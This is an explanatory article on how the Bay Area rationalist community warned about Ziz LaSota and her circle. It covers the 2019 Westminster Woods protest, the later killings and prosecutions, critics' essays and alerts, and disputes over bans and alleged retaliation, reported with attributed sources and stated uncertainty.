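# Rationalist community warnings about Ziz and the "Zizians," 2019–2022

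## Ziz, CFAR, MIRI and the protest of November 2019

"Zizians" is a label that critics gave to the blogger Ziz LaSota and a loose circle of associates, whom prosecutors and reporters have linked to six violent deaths in the United States between 2022 and 2025. The people it refers to do not use the name or accept that they are a group or have a leader. Ziz and the earliest associates came out of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, whose members try to reason better and worry about risks from advanced artificial intelligence. From 2019 on, people and institutions in that community shut them out of events, moderated them online and published warnings about them. Ziz's side called this retaliation against whistleblowers. The dispute began with two small Berkeley nonprofits and became public on 15 November 2019, at a camp in the woods of Sonoma County.

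### The community and its institutions

The rationalist community grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays on reasoning and long Harry Potter fan novel drew readers to the forum LessWrong. LessWrong is still the community's main meeting place online and has its own moderators. Many rationalists also belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

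Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger advanced AI could pose to humanity. MIRI ran some of its programs jointly with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which has taught workshops on reasoning since 2012. SFist's *Four People in Guy Fawkes Masks Scare Sonoma Retreat* (2019) unflatteringly describes these workshops as expensive courses that taught people to train their minds like software and fix their "bugs," CFAR's term for bad habits and other problems. The method drew on AI research and cognitive behavioral therapy, and the workshops included talks on "x-risks," meaning threats to the whole planet, including AI. Past participants returned for alumni reunions, some with their families. CFAR was one way for newcomers who hoped to work on AI risk to enter the field.

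### Ziz's path

Ziz LaSota, who appears as Jack LaSota in police and court records, earned a computer engineering degree from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, interned at NASA and dropped out of a master's program in Illinois. She then moved to the Bay Area, hoping to join the effective altruists and rationalists, whose writing she had read closely.

Much of the inside information about the next few years comes from *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz's character*, a post Gwen Danielson wrote after breaking with Ziz's philosophy. The post is detailed but partisan, since Danielson still defends Ziz's character and was one of the four people arrested in 2019. Danielson and Ziz met at LessWrong meetups in Berkeley in 2016. Danielson was living on a sailboat to save on rent, and in January 2017 Ziz offered to pay the docking costs in return for a place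 on board.

On the boat they talked through the ideas that became the first posts on Ziz's blog, Sinceriously. By Danielson's account those posts dealt with inner cohesion and self-trust. Ziz was partly carrying on CFAR's own project. She was also arguing against a habit common among rationalists at the time, that of getting oneself to work by means of threats against oneself. (Danielson's example is Beeminder, a service that charges its users money when they miss their goals.)

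Ziz tended to explain her ideas through fiction. Her name comes from a character in the web serial *Worm*, and she called herself a Sith, after the dark order in *Star Wars*. Danielson says Ziz meant a "light side" Sith, who combines the altruism of the Jedi with the passion and appetite for power of their enemies. The idea was that real altruism comes from the heart, and that self-restraint and social pressure do nothing to strengthen it. Ziz also used her blog to present her hemisphere theory, the claim that each half of the brain is a separate person with its own moral nature and gender. Danielson claims a still unpublished version of this theory as original work, and complains that online accounts of it are distorted.

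Another influence was the "Gervais Principle," a series of essays by the blogger Venkatesh Rao that takes a very cynical view of institutions. Danielson says it made both of them pushy and demanding with ordinary institutions, though at first they still dealt earnestly with effective altruists.

A couple of months after Ziz moved aboard, the pair came up with Rationalist Fleet, a small fleet of boats that would provide cheap housing for people working on AI safety and in effective altruism. They reasoned that Bay Area rents pushed talented people into corporate jobs, and that people who paid almost no rent could work on AI safety instead. They and some friends bought a Second World War-era tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to Pillar Point Harbor, south of San Francisco. The upkeep proved too much for them. Danielson shut the project down in 2019 in favor of open designs for custom RVs, and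 several of the group moved into trailers and converted box trucks. Curtis Lind, who kept a boat in the same harbor, later offered them space on a lot he owned in Vallejo, northeast of San Francisco.

### The turn against CFAR and MIRI

Ziz's relations with CFAR had gone bad by then. Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR, had tried to keep Ziz out of a fellowship program because of her beliefs and her behavior at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. More staff members then raised concerns, and CFAR stopped inviting Ziz.

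Ziz and her associates had their own grievances, three of which came up repeatedly. They alleged that CFAR and MIRI discriminated against trans women, a personal matter for Ziz, who is transgender, as are several of the others. They alleged that donors' money had been used to pay off a former staff member who had accused MIRI's leaders of sexual misconduct and of covering it up. They also said that both organizations ignored animals while pursuing an AI that would be friendly to humans. The first two are factual claims about identifiable people and remain allegations. The complaint about animals is a moral one, and it weighed heavily with vegans who considered eating meat a grave wrong.

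The protesters also had a plainer complaint, that CFAR did not deliver what it sold. SFist quoted a flyer that deputies found at the protest, in which the protesters wrote that CFAR "do not appreciably develop novel rationality/mental tech" and that events had long ago falsified its founding premise that people lacked the tools to think. They seem to have taken CFAR's promises very seriously and been disappointed.

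According to the LessWrong wiki's *Westminster Woods Protest* (2025), court records show that before the protest Ziz sent a mass email to members of both organizations at 3:36 a.m. She accused them of various ethical breaches and told recipients who did not want to "die with this plague consuming our world" to stop placing their hopes in these institutions. The wiki page's text is mostly AI-written and needs checking against its sources.

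A few months after the protest, Danielson wrote a long post setting out the case against CFAR. Danielson now disagrees with some of its claims about MIRI and regrets a passage about two individuals, but largely stands by the rest.

### The protest at Westminster Woods

CFAR held its 2019 alumni reunion at Westminster Woods, a camp on the Bohemian Highway near Occidental and Camp Meeker. The Press Democrat's *Deputies working to identify suspects in Camp Meeker incident* (2019) reports that 24 children from Marin County were also there that Friday afternoon, on a ropes course about a mile from the adults the protesters had come to confront.

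The fullest official account is the Sonoma County Sheriff's Office's *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (2019). At about 3:40 p.m. deputies went to the camp after a call about unwanted people. The caller also reported a person with a gun. A small bus and a box truck blocked the two entrances, so nobody could leave, and a Toyota Prius was near the main office. Deputies first detained an unarmed man who claimed to be a reporter, then three people in costume, and then a fourth. These four wore black hooded robes, black gloves, black silicone shoe covers and the Guy Fawkes masks associated with the hacker collective Anonymous. Between them they had two walkie-talkies, a body camera and a can of pepper spray. They yelled when deputies handcuffed them and would not follow orders. Deputies also found flyers and a written plan for the protest.

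The police response was large because of a reported gun. *Weird goings on at Westminster Woods*, in The Healdsburg Tribune, says a camp employee made the call, and The Press Democrat likewise traced the report to staff members who had seen one protester with what they believed was a firearm. Ziz's side later accused people at CFAR of having made a false report. Lieutenant Brandon Cutting told the newspaper that the response "would mirror (that for) an armed person at a schoolyard." SWAT officers spread out through the camp with a helicopter overhead, the highway patrol closed the road, and a bomb squad searched the vehicles. Staff had barricaded themselves in cabins for fear of a gunman. The SWAT team drove about 36 people out in an armored vehicle, including the visiting children, and a school bus took some 50 people in all to the Occidental fire station. A systematic search of the property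 found no gun. The incident lasted about four hours.

Early reports differ about the fifth person. The Healdsburg paper reported that five men in robes had been arrested. Cutting said on Saturday that the fifth had been part of the plan but backed out when he saw what the others were doing. By Monday the Sheriff's Office said only that the man had claimed to be a reporter, that he had committed no crime, and that detectives had let him go.

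It is harder to establish how menacing the protest was meant to be. The Sheriff's Office stated that the protesters "were not peaceful." Danielson calls the plan "peaceful but annoying" and says it included a series of talks on mental techniques, building off-grid RVs, and how the community could change course to get better outcomes from AI. Such talks would not have required a blockade. Adam Scholl, one of the reunion's organizers, gave an account closer to Danielson's than to the police's. In a message to alumni the next day, quoted by SFist, he wrote that the affair appeared to have been "aggressive but non-violent protest theatre" by people whose reasons the organizers did not fully understand. The reunion went on that Saturday. But people inside the camp on Friday could not have known the protesters' intentions, and had only masked strangers, blocked exits and word of a gun to go on.

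Police identified the four by their fingerprints because they would not give their names. They were LaSota and Emma Borhanian, both 28, Danielson, 25, and Alexander Leatham, 24, who goes by Somni. CFAR's organizers said they knew two of the four and had already told them to stay away from events. Deputies arrested all four for felony child endangerment, false imprisonment and conspiracy, and for resisting arrest, trespassing and wearing a mask while committing a crime. Bail was $50,000 each, and Borhanian posted it the next day. According to the LessWrong wiki, which cites the Press Democrat, prosecutors had reduced some of the felonies to misdemeanors by 19 November, and bail for some of the defendants had dropped to $10,000.

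The protesters then sued Sonoma County in federal court. They alleged wrongful arrest, excessive force, denial of medication in jail and mockery for being transgender. Danielson has also alleged sexual assault and torture by the police. The court dismissed the suit.

The criminal case lasted more than six years. In August 2022 LaSota appeared to have drowned in a boating accident, but she was alive. Authorities allege that she faked her death to escape the Sonoma charges, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). Danielson, who cut ties with the other three in March 2022, returned to California to face the case and in 2026 pleaded no contest to trespassing, conspiracy, wearing a mask and resisting arrest, by then charged as misdemeanors. Danielson regrets the protest but maintains that it broke no law and says the two worst charges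 proved too weak to bring to trial.

### The later criminal cases

Three of the six deaths came in late 2022 and three in January 2025. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, who was suing tenants on his Vallejo lot for unpaid rent, said he was attacked and stabbed there; he shot two people, killing Borhanian and wounding Leatham. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) cites documents that place LaSota among those who had lived on the property. Prosecutors charged Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, with the attempted murder of Lind and, on the theory that the attack caused her death, with the murder of Borhanian. Courthouse News reported that a judge suspended Dao's case in December 2025 over competency concerns, and the trial is now due to start in January 2027. On 31 December 2022 Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their home in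 Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. Prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with first-degree murder on 24 June 2026. She had earlier denied any role, and Holly Ramer's Associated Press article *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* reported that authorities do not believe she acted alone. On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack. Prosecutors allege that Maximilian Snyder killed him to prevent that testimony, according to the reporter Anna Bauman, and Snyder was still awaiting trial in early 2026. Three days after Lind's death, the Border Patrol agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the circle, died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont. Bauckholt's companion, Teresa Youngblut, has pleaded not guilty to murder; federal prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, and in September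 2026 the court held its first hearing in more than a year. Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in rural Maryland in February 2025, and early in 2026 their trial there on gun, drug and trespassing charges was postponed to June, WHYY reported. LaSota has also pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. None of the charges against her is for a killing. Her lawyer asked for a competency evaluation in March 2026, and on 12 November Justin Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported that she will represent herself.

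## What the warnings said and who gave them

CFAR gave the first warning within days of the protest. According to the LessWrong wiki, it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had already asked two of the four protesters not to attend its events because of "prior erratic behavior." The coverage identifies neither the pair nor the behavior. CFAR had some reason to be brief, since the protesters faced felony charges. Its statement showed that the exclusion came before the protest and so could not be a punishment for it, but gave no idea what to watch for to someone who met Ziz the following week. Only Adam Scholl came close to giving advice, telling alumni in a message quoted by SFist that it was "totally reasonable" to skip the rest of the reunion. The flyers also attacked MIRI, but no public statement from MIRI is known.

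### The LessWrong thread of December 2019

Five weeks after the protest, CFAR staff opened a question-and-answer thread on LessWrong to go with their annual fundraiser. One user asked them to explain the incident. Another said this was probably the least important question there and that the answer was "some people are nuts," but that it was also the one they most wanted answered.

Dan, who had worked at CFAR since 2012, replied that all four protesters lived in the Bay Area and mixed with the rationalist community, and that three had attended a CFAR workshop. Two of them were close to each other, and CFAR had banned them both before the reunion over "a bunch of concerning things they've done." He did not know how the other two had become involved. He thought the group had wanted a big, dramatic event that would attract attention, and he described the bulk of their complaints as "false or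 hard to follow," though a complaint that is hard to follow may still be true. He added that people were looking into both the concerns about the protesters and the protesters' complaints, but he did not say who those people were or what the concerns were.

Ziz and Danielson were posting in the same thread. A moderator deleted six of their comments and banned both of them until 19 March 2020, while the moderators decided what to do in the longer term. The moderator did not want them around or want to give them a platform, citing both people's record of being "aggressive offline" and Ziz's record of being aggressive online too. The moderator added, "I explicitly don't want to judge the content of their allegations."

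The rest of the thread is the best evidence that the moderators were not simply protecting CFAR from criticism. Ben Pace, a regular writer on the site, complained that many people at CFAR events, and increasingly its staff, did not seem to share LessWrong's basic ideas about evidence and reasoning. Others asked why CFAR should exist and what it was doing to avoid becoming a cult. Someone asked whether it had given up original research into rationality, as the protesters' flyer had more or less alleged. The moderators left all of these comments up, but none concerned sexual misconduct or donors' money, so they cannot show how the moderators would have treated those allegations from a politer source.

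A moderator later gave a slightly different reason for the ban, saying that the two had kept spamming the thread. This moderator recalled no further action against them and wrote that posting the misconduct allegations on LessWrong would not be grounds for a ban, even if some of the accusations were false. That policy is reasonable, but it did not help readers in 2019. They could no longer see the six comments and had no description of the offline aggression, so they had to take the moderator's word for both.

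They also had no higher authority to turn to. In another answer in the thread Pace had joined, a CFAR staff member wrote that the Bay Area community had split into factions that did not trust one another's judgment, even on whether a given person's behavior was out of bounds. The staff member found it very hard to imagine a committee that everyone would trust, perhaps especially after it ruled against someone who badly wanted to stay. The comment does not mention Ziz, but it may help explain why the next warning came from a pseudonymous writer with a website.

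### "The Zizians"

Apollo Mojave wrote in *The Zizians*, "The purpose of this document is to warn you not to join them!" Mojave counted at least nine people around Ziz who endorsed her ideas, and called her a "master manipulator" with a particular interest in AI risk researchers. According to Mojave, Ziz approached these researchers with offers of "mental tech," techniques for working on one's own mind. Mojave said Ziz's purpose was to build a singleton, a single power in control of the world, that would reward the people she liked and hurt those she did not.

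The essay is undated. Mojave treats the protest as recent and the conspiracy charge as still pending, and shows no knowledge of any events in 2022. People discussing the essay online date it to 2020, which fits these details.

Mojave's account opens by describing "five masked protesters in black robes" when there were four. The Healdsburg Tribune had made the same mistake, though both give the right number of arrests further down. More seriously, Mojave attributes the huge police response to the sinister costumes and never mentions the report of a gun. The costumes did play a part. According to SFist, a sheriff's spokesperson told reporters that people who hide their identities can be really dangerous to deal with. But a reader of Mojave's account would think that robes and masks alone had brought out a SWAT team.

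#### Good and nongood

Much of the essay is about hemisphere theory. In Mojave's summary, a person is made of "core" and "structure." Structure is whatever someone has acquired, such as skills and an identity. Core is the underlying part that makes choices, and only it matters morally. Each hemisphere has its own core.

Cores are either "good" or "nongood." A nongood core acts with its full powers only when its own survival or its offspring are at stake, because a filter holds it back otherwise. Sometimes the filter breaks, and the result is a good core, which can use those same powers to help others. Nobody can change the core they have.

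Mojave gives the proportions as about 95 percent nongood, about 5 percent "single good," with one good core, and 0.25 percent "double good." The last figure rests on Mojave's impression that Ziz thinks each core breaks independently of the other, and it is inconsistent with the rest. If each core has a 5 percent chance of being good, both are good in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent of people, as Mojave says. But exactly one is good in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, almost twice Mojave's figure. For single goods to be 5 percent of the population, each core's chance of being good would have to be about 2.6 percent, which would make about one person in 1,500 double good. The error could be Mojave's or Ziz's.

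Mojave alleges that Ziz considered herself double good and told almost everyone she was recruiting that they were single good. Only double goods were supposed to be capable of full altruism, so a recruit who believed this had accepted a lower moral rank than Ziz's that no effort could improve. Ziz also claimed to know things about people's hidden halves that they could not check. Mojave describes her telling people who thought of themselves as good that their other half was evil, and telling people who professed no morals that half of them was a saint.

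The theory gets some of its plausibility from real neurology. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibers that joins the two hemispheres, and in laboratory tests of these patients each hemisphere can respond to things the other has not seen. In an ordinary brain the band is intact and the hemispheres constantly exchange signals. No experiment has shown that a hemisphere has its own fixed moral character or gender. Critics on LessWrong also objected that each of the two supposed people can use both hands. That would be odd if each lived in one hemisphere, since a hemisphere mainly controls the opposite side of the body.

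#### Sleep, isolation and language

Ziz's circle practiced a technique that was supposed to rest one hemisphere of the brain at a time. Mojave's gravest charge is that Ziz exploited the resulting exhaustion and confusion to persuade people that they were two persons. Mojave acknowledges that the practice might create the feeling of being two people rather than reveal it, and warns that it leaves a false sense of being rested. Sleep loss clouds judgment, but it is much harder to establish that Ziz used it deliberately to control people. The only witness Mojave names in this part of the essay is Jay W, a former associate who had written about Ziz on a blog.

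The same essay discusses the 2018 suicide of Maia Pasek, a rationalist blogger. Mojave alleges that Ziz "played a large role" in it, citing one unnamed person "familiar with the matter," and draws a conclusion from that account using steps qualified with "supposedly" and "probably." Ziz had written about Pasek on her own blog, and Mojave says she skipped over the details "for obvious reasons," which treats the omission as an admission of guilt. The allegation is still disputed, and the essay contains no evidence that could settle it.

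Jay W is again the source for the claim that Ziz cut people off from those close to them. Mojave quotes a comment that "Ziz tried to break up a happy marriage" so that one of the partners would spend more time trying to save the world. This is one person's account of one case, but the accusation is specific and its source is at least partly identified. Mojave also mentions Ziz's habit of asking potential recruits to move onto her boat, but concedes that there was nothing very wrong with that in itself.

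The case about language is stronger because the evidence is Ziz's own published writing. On her blog, she calls enemies "vampires" and most people "zombies," and gives private meanings to ordinary words such as "good," "justice" and "alive." Mojave thinks this vocabulary was so hard to learn that it separated those who had learned it from everyone else. Mojave also thinks it built Ziz's moral verdicts into the words, so that people had to repeat those verdicts even to argue with her followers. The essay quotes a passage in which Ziz decides that "good" fits her values after all and refuses to let people who accept meat-eating claim the word. She objects there to a usage that would make her call herself a villain. Mojave takes her to mean that she would fight every use of the word she disagreed with, which goes a little further than the quoted lines.

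Mojave makes several other claims without supporting quotations. Mojave writes that new members usually had to become vegan if they wanted to stay, and that Zizians see liberalism as a Communist or a Nazi would, as an opening for vice and corruption. Mojave also claims that Ziz sought out transgender people, on the theory that those who had lost their families and housing were easier to recruit. Mojave's evidence for this is who turned up at the protest, but a group of friends would look much the same.

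#### Threats of punishment

Mojave says Ziz wanted "Nuremberg Trials" of meat-eaters after the singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses human beings, but acknowledges that she did not write about this publicly. Mojave cites the pamphlet from the protest as a public threat because it contains the line "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it." Mojave interprets "all those who would build it" as anyone working toward a superhuman AI without being vegan. On this reading, an AI that served current human values might keep animals in misery forever, and its makers would then have built hell.

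This reading is plausible given how strongly the protesters felt about animals. But neither "vegan" nor "nongood" appears in the passage, and the line is part of an answer to a question about what would prevent an evil singleton. The text that follows warns against feeling safe because of that answer. Although the pamphlet endorses punishment, it reads more like an argument about the far future than a threat to anybody at the camp.

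Mojave's other piece of evidence is a story from Ziz's post *Net Negative* about killing four ants in a bathtub so that she could shower before work. Mojave says it shows that Ziz gives insects about the same moral worth as people. Ziz does call the ants people, but in the lines Mojave quotes she also writes that she did not know whether ants had feelings, and that turning up at work smelling bad seemed likely to do the world more harm than their deaths. Elsewhere in the post, Ziz recalls a CFAR workshop where Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, told her she could be strategically important, but Mojave's portrait of Ziz gives no hint of this.

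#### What others who knew her said

Other first-hand accounts are mixed. Danielson defends Ziz, and LessWrong users who had met her disagreed about her. One had talked with her and found her neither threatening nor unpredictable. Another remembered her manner as "off," but so many rationalists behave unusually that it had been hard to conclude much from this before the protest.

A third user was obsessed with Ziz's blog for years, despite being horrified by it at first. A trusted friend had recommended it, and others kept insisting that it was important. This supports part of what Mojave wrote about the pull of the language. Yet the user did not mainly blame Ziz, and said that the obsession was kept going by another person, who was terrified of AI doom and read the blog as a form of self-harm. If that account is right, the blog could do harm without any recruiting by Ziz, and avoiding her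 in person would not have been enough protection.

### The 2023 alert

The next major warning was an anonymous blog post that appeared in early 2023, after three people had died. A LessWrong user linked to it and copied its opening onto the forum, but made a point of not claiming to have written it. The anonymous author wrote it because some rationalists now feared physical attack, whereas Mojave had wanted to stop people from being talked into something.

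The author gave several reasons for that fear. Ziz had repeatedly called for the deaths of many different classes of people over the previous few years, and had apparently faked her own death. The author also cited the sword attack on Curtis Lind in Vallejo, which court records and news reports described, and the deaths of Michelle Zajko's parents. The author had gathered that police in Pennsylvania thought it very plausible that one or more of Ziz, Zajko and Daniel Blank had been involved in the parents' deaths.

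This evidence was better than Mojave's, though it varied in quality. The Vallejo account rested on documents. The Pennsylvania account relayed a police theory secondhand, though prosecutors eventually charged Zajko. The author suspected that Danielson had also faked a death, in April 2022, and wrote that police had seen both Danielson and Ziz alive at the scene in Vallejo that November. This is hard to reconcile with Danielson's later account of cutting ties with the others in March 2022.

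The author expected to have some facts wrong and offered to correct them. The author advised readers to think about what to do if their best guess was mistaken as well as if it was right, and said there were no concrete plans for more violence that the author knew of. Readers were also advised to take whatever precautions made sense in their own situation and to pass on information, even if it seemed minor, or at least tell a friend.

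The two warnings drew on some of the same material. Mojave had also read Ziz's writing on punishment, but took it to refer to a future ruled by a superhuman AI. Until then, Mojave thought the people in danger were Ziz's recruits and the protesters themselves, whose refusal ever to surrender Mojave expected to lead to jail or death. By 2023, readers could consider Ziz's calls for killing alongside a stabbing, a fatal shooting and a double homicide. When the alert appeared, Ziz was in custody in Pennsylvania on charges of obstructing the investigation there, and the alert's author did not know where Zajko, Blank or Danielson were.

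## Objections that the community acted unfairly or too late

Ziz's side, and some readers with no tie to her, think the community punished whistleblowers, while others think it indulged a dangerous person for years. Both complaints could be right, since an organization can admit someone who frightens its own staff and later fail to give that person's accusations a fair hearing.

### The call to the police

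Ziz's side accuses CFAR staff of "swatting" the 2019 protesters, which means making a false emergency report to get armed police sent to someone. The accusation is true only if someone at CFAR made or prompted the call while knowing there was no gun.

The evidence suggests that camp staff called the police. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary of the police incident report, staff reported a "possible person with a gun," and local newspapers identified them as camp employees. A CFAR team member recalled telling colleagues that Ziz seemed to have arrived, and hearing from a venue employee that the venue could handle it. The claim that CFAR called the police circulated anyway, and one LessWrong user who had repeated it later concluded that it probably came from Ziz's side. Danielson still describes the protesters as victims of a false report, but now says that the people they spoke to on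 arrival were camp staff, not CFAR staff.

There is also no evidence that the caller lied. The report was wrong, but a frightened employee could have mistaken a walkie-talkie or a can of pepper spray for a weapon. The police seem to have made a similar mistake. According to one later press account, after arresting the four, they thought a fifth protester had a hatchet, but the person turned out to be a maintenance worker.

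CFAR may still have contributed to the alarm. A commenter on Danielson's post who had been driving to the reunion that day wrote that Ziz and her friends had bought tickets, that CFAR had refunded them and told them not to come, and that people connected with CFAR had received threatening-sounding emails from Ziz that week. The commenter assumed, without first-hand knowledge, that somebody had then warned the camp. If so, the warning led the employees to expect trouble, but passing on a sincere worry is very different from swatting.

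Another commenter thought the worry was reasonable because Ziz's email that morning had gone to more than 100 people and used the words "If you do not want to die" twice. The commenter also cited a line in which Ziz seemed to recommend killing people, but someone else pointed out that she wrote it in 2022, so it could not have alarmed anybody in 2019.

### The lawsuit and Danielson's later account

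The protesters' civil rights suit was against Sonoma County and concerned the arrests and what happened in jail, so even a victory would not have shown whether CFAR acted unfairly. In an earlier blog post, which the LessWrong wiki summarizes, Danielson also alleged intentional medical harm that night and the denial of food, water and a lawyer. No trial tested these serious claims, because the suit was dismissed.

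By then, the plaintiffs could not realistically pursue the case. *Key figure in Zizian group tied to Vermont border patrol shooting* (Bauman and Brown, 2025) reports that their lawyer, Jerold Friedman, asked to withdraw in January 2023. He had not heard from Ziz in a year, and her mother and her criminal lawyer had told him that she was dead. He had also heard a rumor that Danielson might have died by suicide. Borhanian had in fact died, and Leatham faced a murder charge. Friedman told the reporters that his impressions of the four had been "all good" when he represented them, and that he did not understand how they had ended up where they were.

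By Danielson's account, the judge in the Sonoma criminal case ruled on 12 August 2025 that Danielson had not known about the children before arriving, and dropped the charges of child endangerment and false imprisonment for lack of a factual basis. Danielson also says that people could and did walk past the parked trucks. The ruling matters to the complaint of unfair treatment because the LessWrong moderator who banned Ziz and Danielson in 2019 had mentioned the false imprisonment charge when explaining the ban. But it does not make the protest harmless, and as one critic told Danielson, not knowing about the children does not shift the blame for frightening them onto other people.

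Danielson also describes mobbing, harassment and death threats after the protest, and sees these as part of how the community shut down an attempt to correct its course. Danielson remembers three death threats, two of them only vaguely, and says that Michelle Zajko later admitted to sending the third and most frightening one. Zajko has since become one of Ziz's closest associates. If Danielson is right, that threat is poor evidence of retaliation by CFAR or its friends.

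Danielson also denies being in Vallejo in November 2022, where the 2023 alert placed both Danielson and Ziz. Danielson says that logs, including a record of a Walmart pickup the day before, show that Danielson was on the other side of the country. An arrest record from a couple of days after the attack on Lind is in Danielson's name, and Danielson guesses that Ziz or somebody else gave the name to police. But Friedman told Bauman and Brown that a Pennsylvania trooper had mentioned a witness who reportedly saw Danielson collecting belongings from the lot that winter. The matter is unresolved.

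### Did the bans silence the allegations against MIRI?

Ziz published a list of community platforms that she said had banned her for revealing that donors' money was used to cover up sexual misconduct at MIRI. Danielson reports losing a LessWrong account, access to several kinds of meetup, and membership of a Discord server and a Facebook group about the protest. Danielson was also afraid of saying the wrong thing while facing criminal charges, and so kept quiet.

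In 2023 a LessWrong reader described how easy it had been to write off most of Ziz's claims about MIRI as delusion or manipulation. The reader had thought the claims "frankly crazy" because Ziz herself seemed "pretty clearly crazy," given her theory of hemispheres and the unhinged tone of her other stories. Then another writer confirmed that a meeting Ziz had described took place, and vaguely confirmed what people had said there, so the reader felt obliged to recalculate "a ton of likelihoods."

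The original mistake was to treat an accuser's unreliability as evidence that the accusation was false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives an allegation a 5 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. If the accuser is ten times more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false, the odds rise to 10 to 19, or about 34 percent. If the accuser would say the same thing either way, the probability stays at 5 percent. It would fall only if the accuser were more likely to make the allegation when it was false, and very few people are unreliable in that way. Ziz's strangeness was a good reason to give her word little weight, but it did not make her allegations about MIRI less likely to be true than they were before she spoke.

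The reader may then have overcorrected. The confirmation concerned a meeting where somebody had discussed the alleged events. This made it less likely that Ziz had invented the story, but Ziz could have accurately repeated a false one. The reader also counted the lack of an official denial as weak evidence for Ziz, but whether it was depends on why the officials were silent. There were secondhand reports of a nondisclosure agreement, and people bound by one would keep quiet whether the story was true or false. The reader reasonably asked why nobody had mentioned the agreement earlier.

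Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, answered in the same discussion. Ziz had written that he called it inappropriate for her to post her allegations there and suggested they were defamatory. Habryka did not believe he had said anything about defamation, and he thinks libel suits are almost never appropriate. Habryka, the moderator who recalled only the 2019 ban, would let others write up the allegations but would probably ban the pair again because their behavior was so far beyond what he would accept. He had recently written three to five pages on the subject in a private Facebook thread that included many rationalists, and he thought it would be good to have something "more central and public."

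That reply addresses the claim that LessWrong prohibited the subject. In practice, though, an ordinary reader had little to go on except Ziz's own writing, because the people who cared most about the allegations could not post them and the fullest response went to a private audience.

Some of the missing argument finally took place in public in 2026, under Danielson's post. Danielson maintained that MIRI had paid to cover up accusations, but professed no strong opinion on whether the misconduct had happened. One respondent answered that MIRI had paid a relatively small sum to end more than six months of harassment, during which the man had impersonated people and sent police to their homes at night. Another, working from memory of MIRI's tax filings, put the amount between $20,000 and $60,000. A third had heard years earlier that the man was a former employee who wanted his past donations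 back after MIRI declined to rehire him, and that the settlement barred most of those involved from discussing it. These are recollections, some secondhand, and the misconduct remains an allegation. But MIRI's defenders in that discussion accepted that it had made a payment, so anyone who had dismissed the whole story because of who was telling it would have been wrong about that part.

A moderator left the same post up but told Danielson not to expect approval for further posts, except perhaps ones with concrete details about what had happened around Ziz. The moderator acknowledged that Danielson might be blameless, but was afraid of being murdered for saying any of this and thought others would be too frightened to argue freely. Danielson, who has never faced a charge of violence, objected to being silenced in advance and wanted to write about AI alignment and mental health. The restriction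 harmed Danielson, who may have done nothing to deserve it. It would make little sense as an attempt to bury accusations, since the only posts the moderator was still willing to consider were those with information about the case.

### The 2018 fellowship

The charge that the community acted too late rests mainly on Anna Salamon's account. She told Bauman and Brown that Ziz came to a five-day CFAR workshop in July 2014 and attended three CFAR events in all. Before the last of them, a month-long summer fellowship in 2018, Salamon tried to persuade a joint admissions committee of CFAR and MIRI to turn Ziz down. The committee overruled her. During the program, she wrote, "I was physically afraid in a way I've never been with anyone else."

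Her reasons included Ziz's ideas about hemispheric sleep, a fixation on apocalyptic events, and how Ziz dealt with other participants. She was especially concerned about Danielson. The two agreed that Ziz was "double good" and Danielson only "single good," which apparently meant that Danielson "had to be watched carefully." This account, from a named witness, supports what Mojave wrote about Ziz ranking her recruits.

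Salamon gave this account in 2025, after six deaths, and people can easily remember fear as stronger than it was. But it has some support from a person who believes they pushed hardest to have Ziz and Danielson at the workshop. They remember Salamon saying during the workshop that Ziz should not be there. They do not recall discussing this with her beforehand and found nothing about it in a quick search of old emails, but warned that their memory was very fuzzy. Salamon may have argued with other committee members instead.

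This person has since concluded that they "truly cannot detect various kinds of pathology" and should leave such judgments to others. They still think there was good reason to invite Ziz, because Ziz was smart, original and insightful at a time when such people were scarce. They were also unsure what evidence Salamon had in 2018. That matters because a committee that hears "this person frightens me" has to decide how much to trust the speaker. One LessWrong user at first praised Salamon as the only sensible person in the room, but later conceded that such fears are hard to put into words. Each oddity has an innocent explanation, and excluding someone without a reason that others can follow is also a kind of unfairness.

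### Hindsight and earlier exclusion

The same user thought the community should have taken a firmer line on drugs, paid more attention to the dangers of self-experimentation and thrown Ziz out sooner. Another user replied that a firmer line on drugs would have been useless, since Ziz said she did not take psychedelics. The first user pointed to writing about LSD that prosecutors say they found in Teresa Youngblut's journal. But Youngblut was 14 or 15 in the summer of 2018, so the journal doesn't show what CFAR should have noticed then. A general ban on self-experimentation would forbid people to try anything that merely seemed like a good idea.

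One person asked whether somebody should have acted when Ziz began to wear black robes, when she took a new name, or when she published her own theory of psychology. They pointed out that odd dress, new names and strange theories were all ordinary among rationalists. A rule strict enough to flag Ziz on those grounds would also have flagged many harmless people. Several community leaders had in any case stopped inviting her to events, and CFAR had barred her from the reunion before she protested there.

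This is a strong argument against using eccentricity as the test, but a weaker one against Salamon, who feared Ziz's conduct as well as her ideas. Another participant in the discussion said Ziz's circle had shown concrete signs that would now lead the participant to exclude such people from many events. Excluding someone can be right even if nobody foresees murder. Salamon told Bauman and Brown that she had considered that the community might produce offshoots, but not "offshoots that were death cults."

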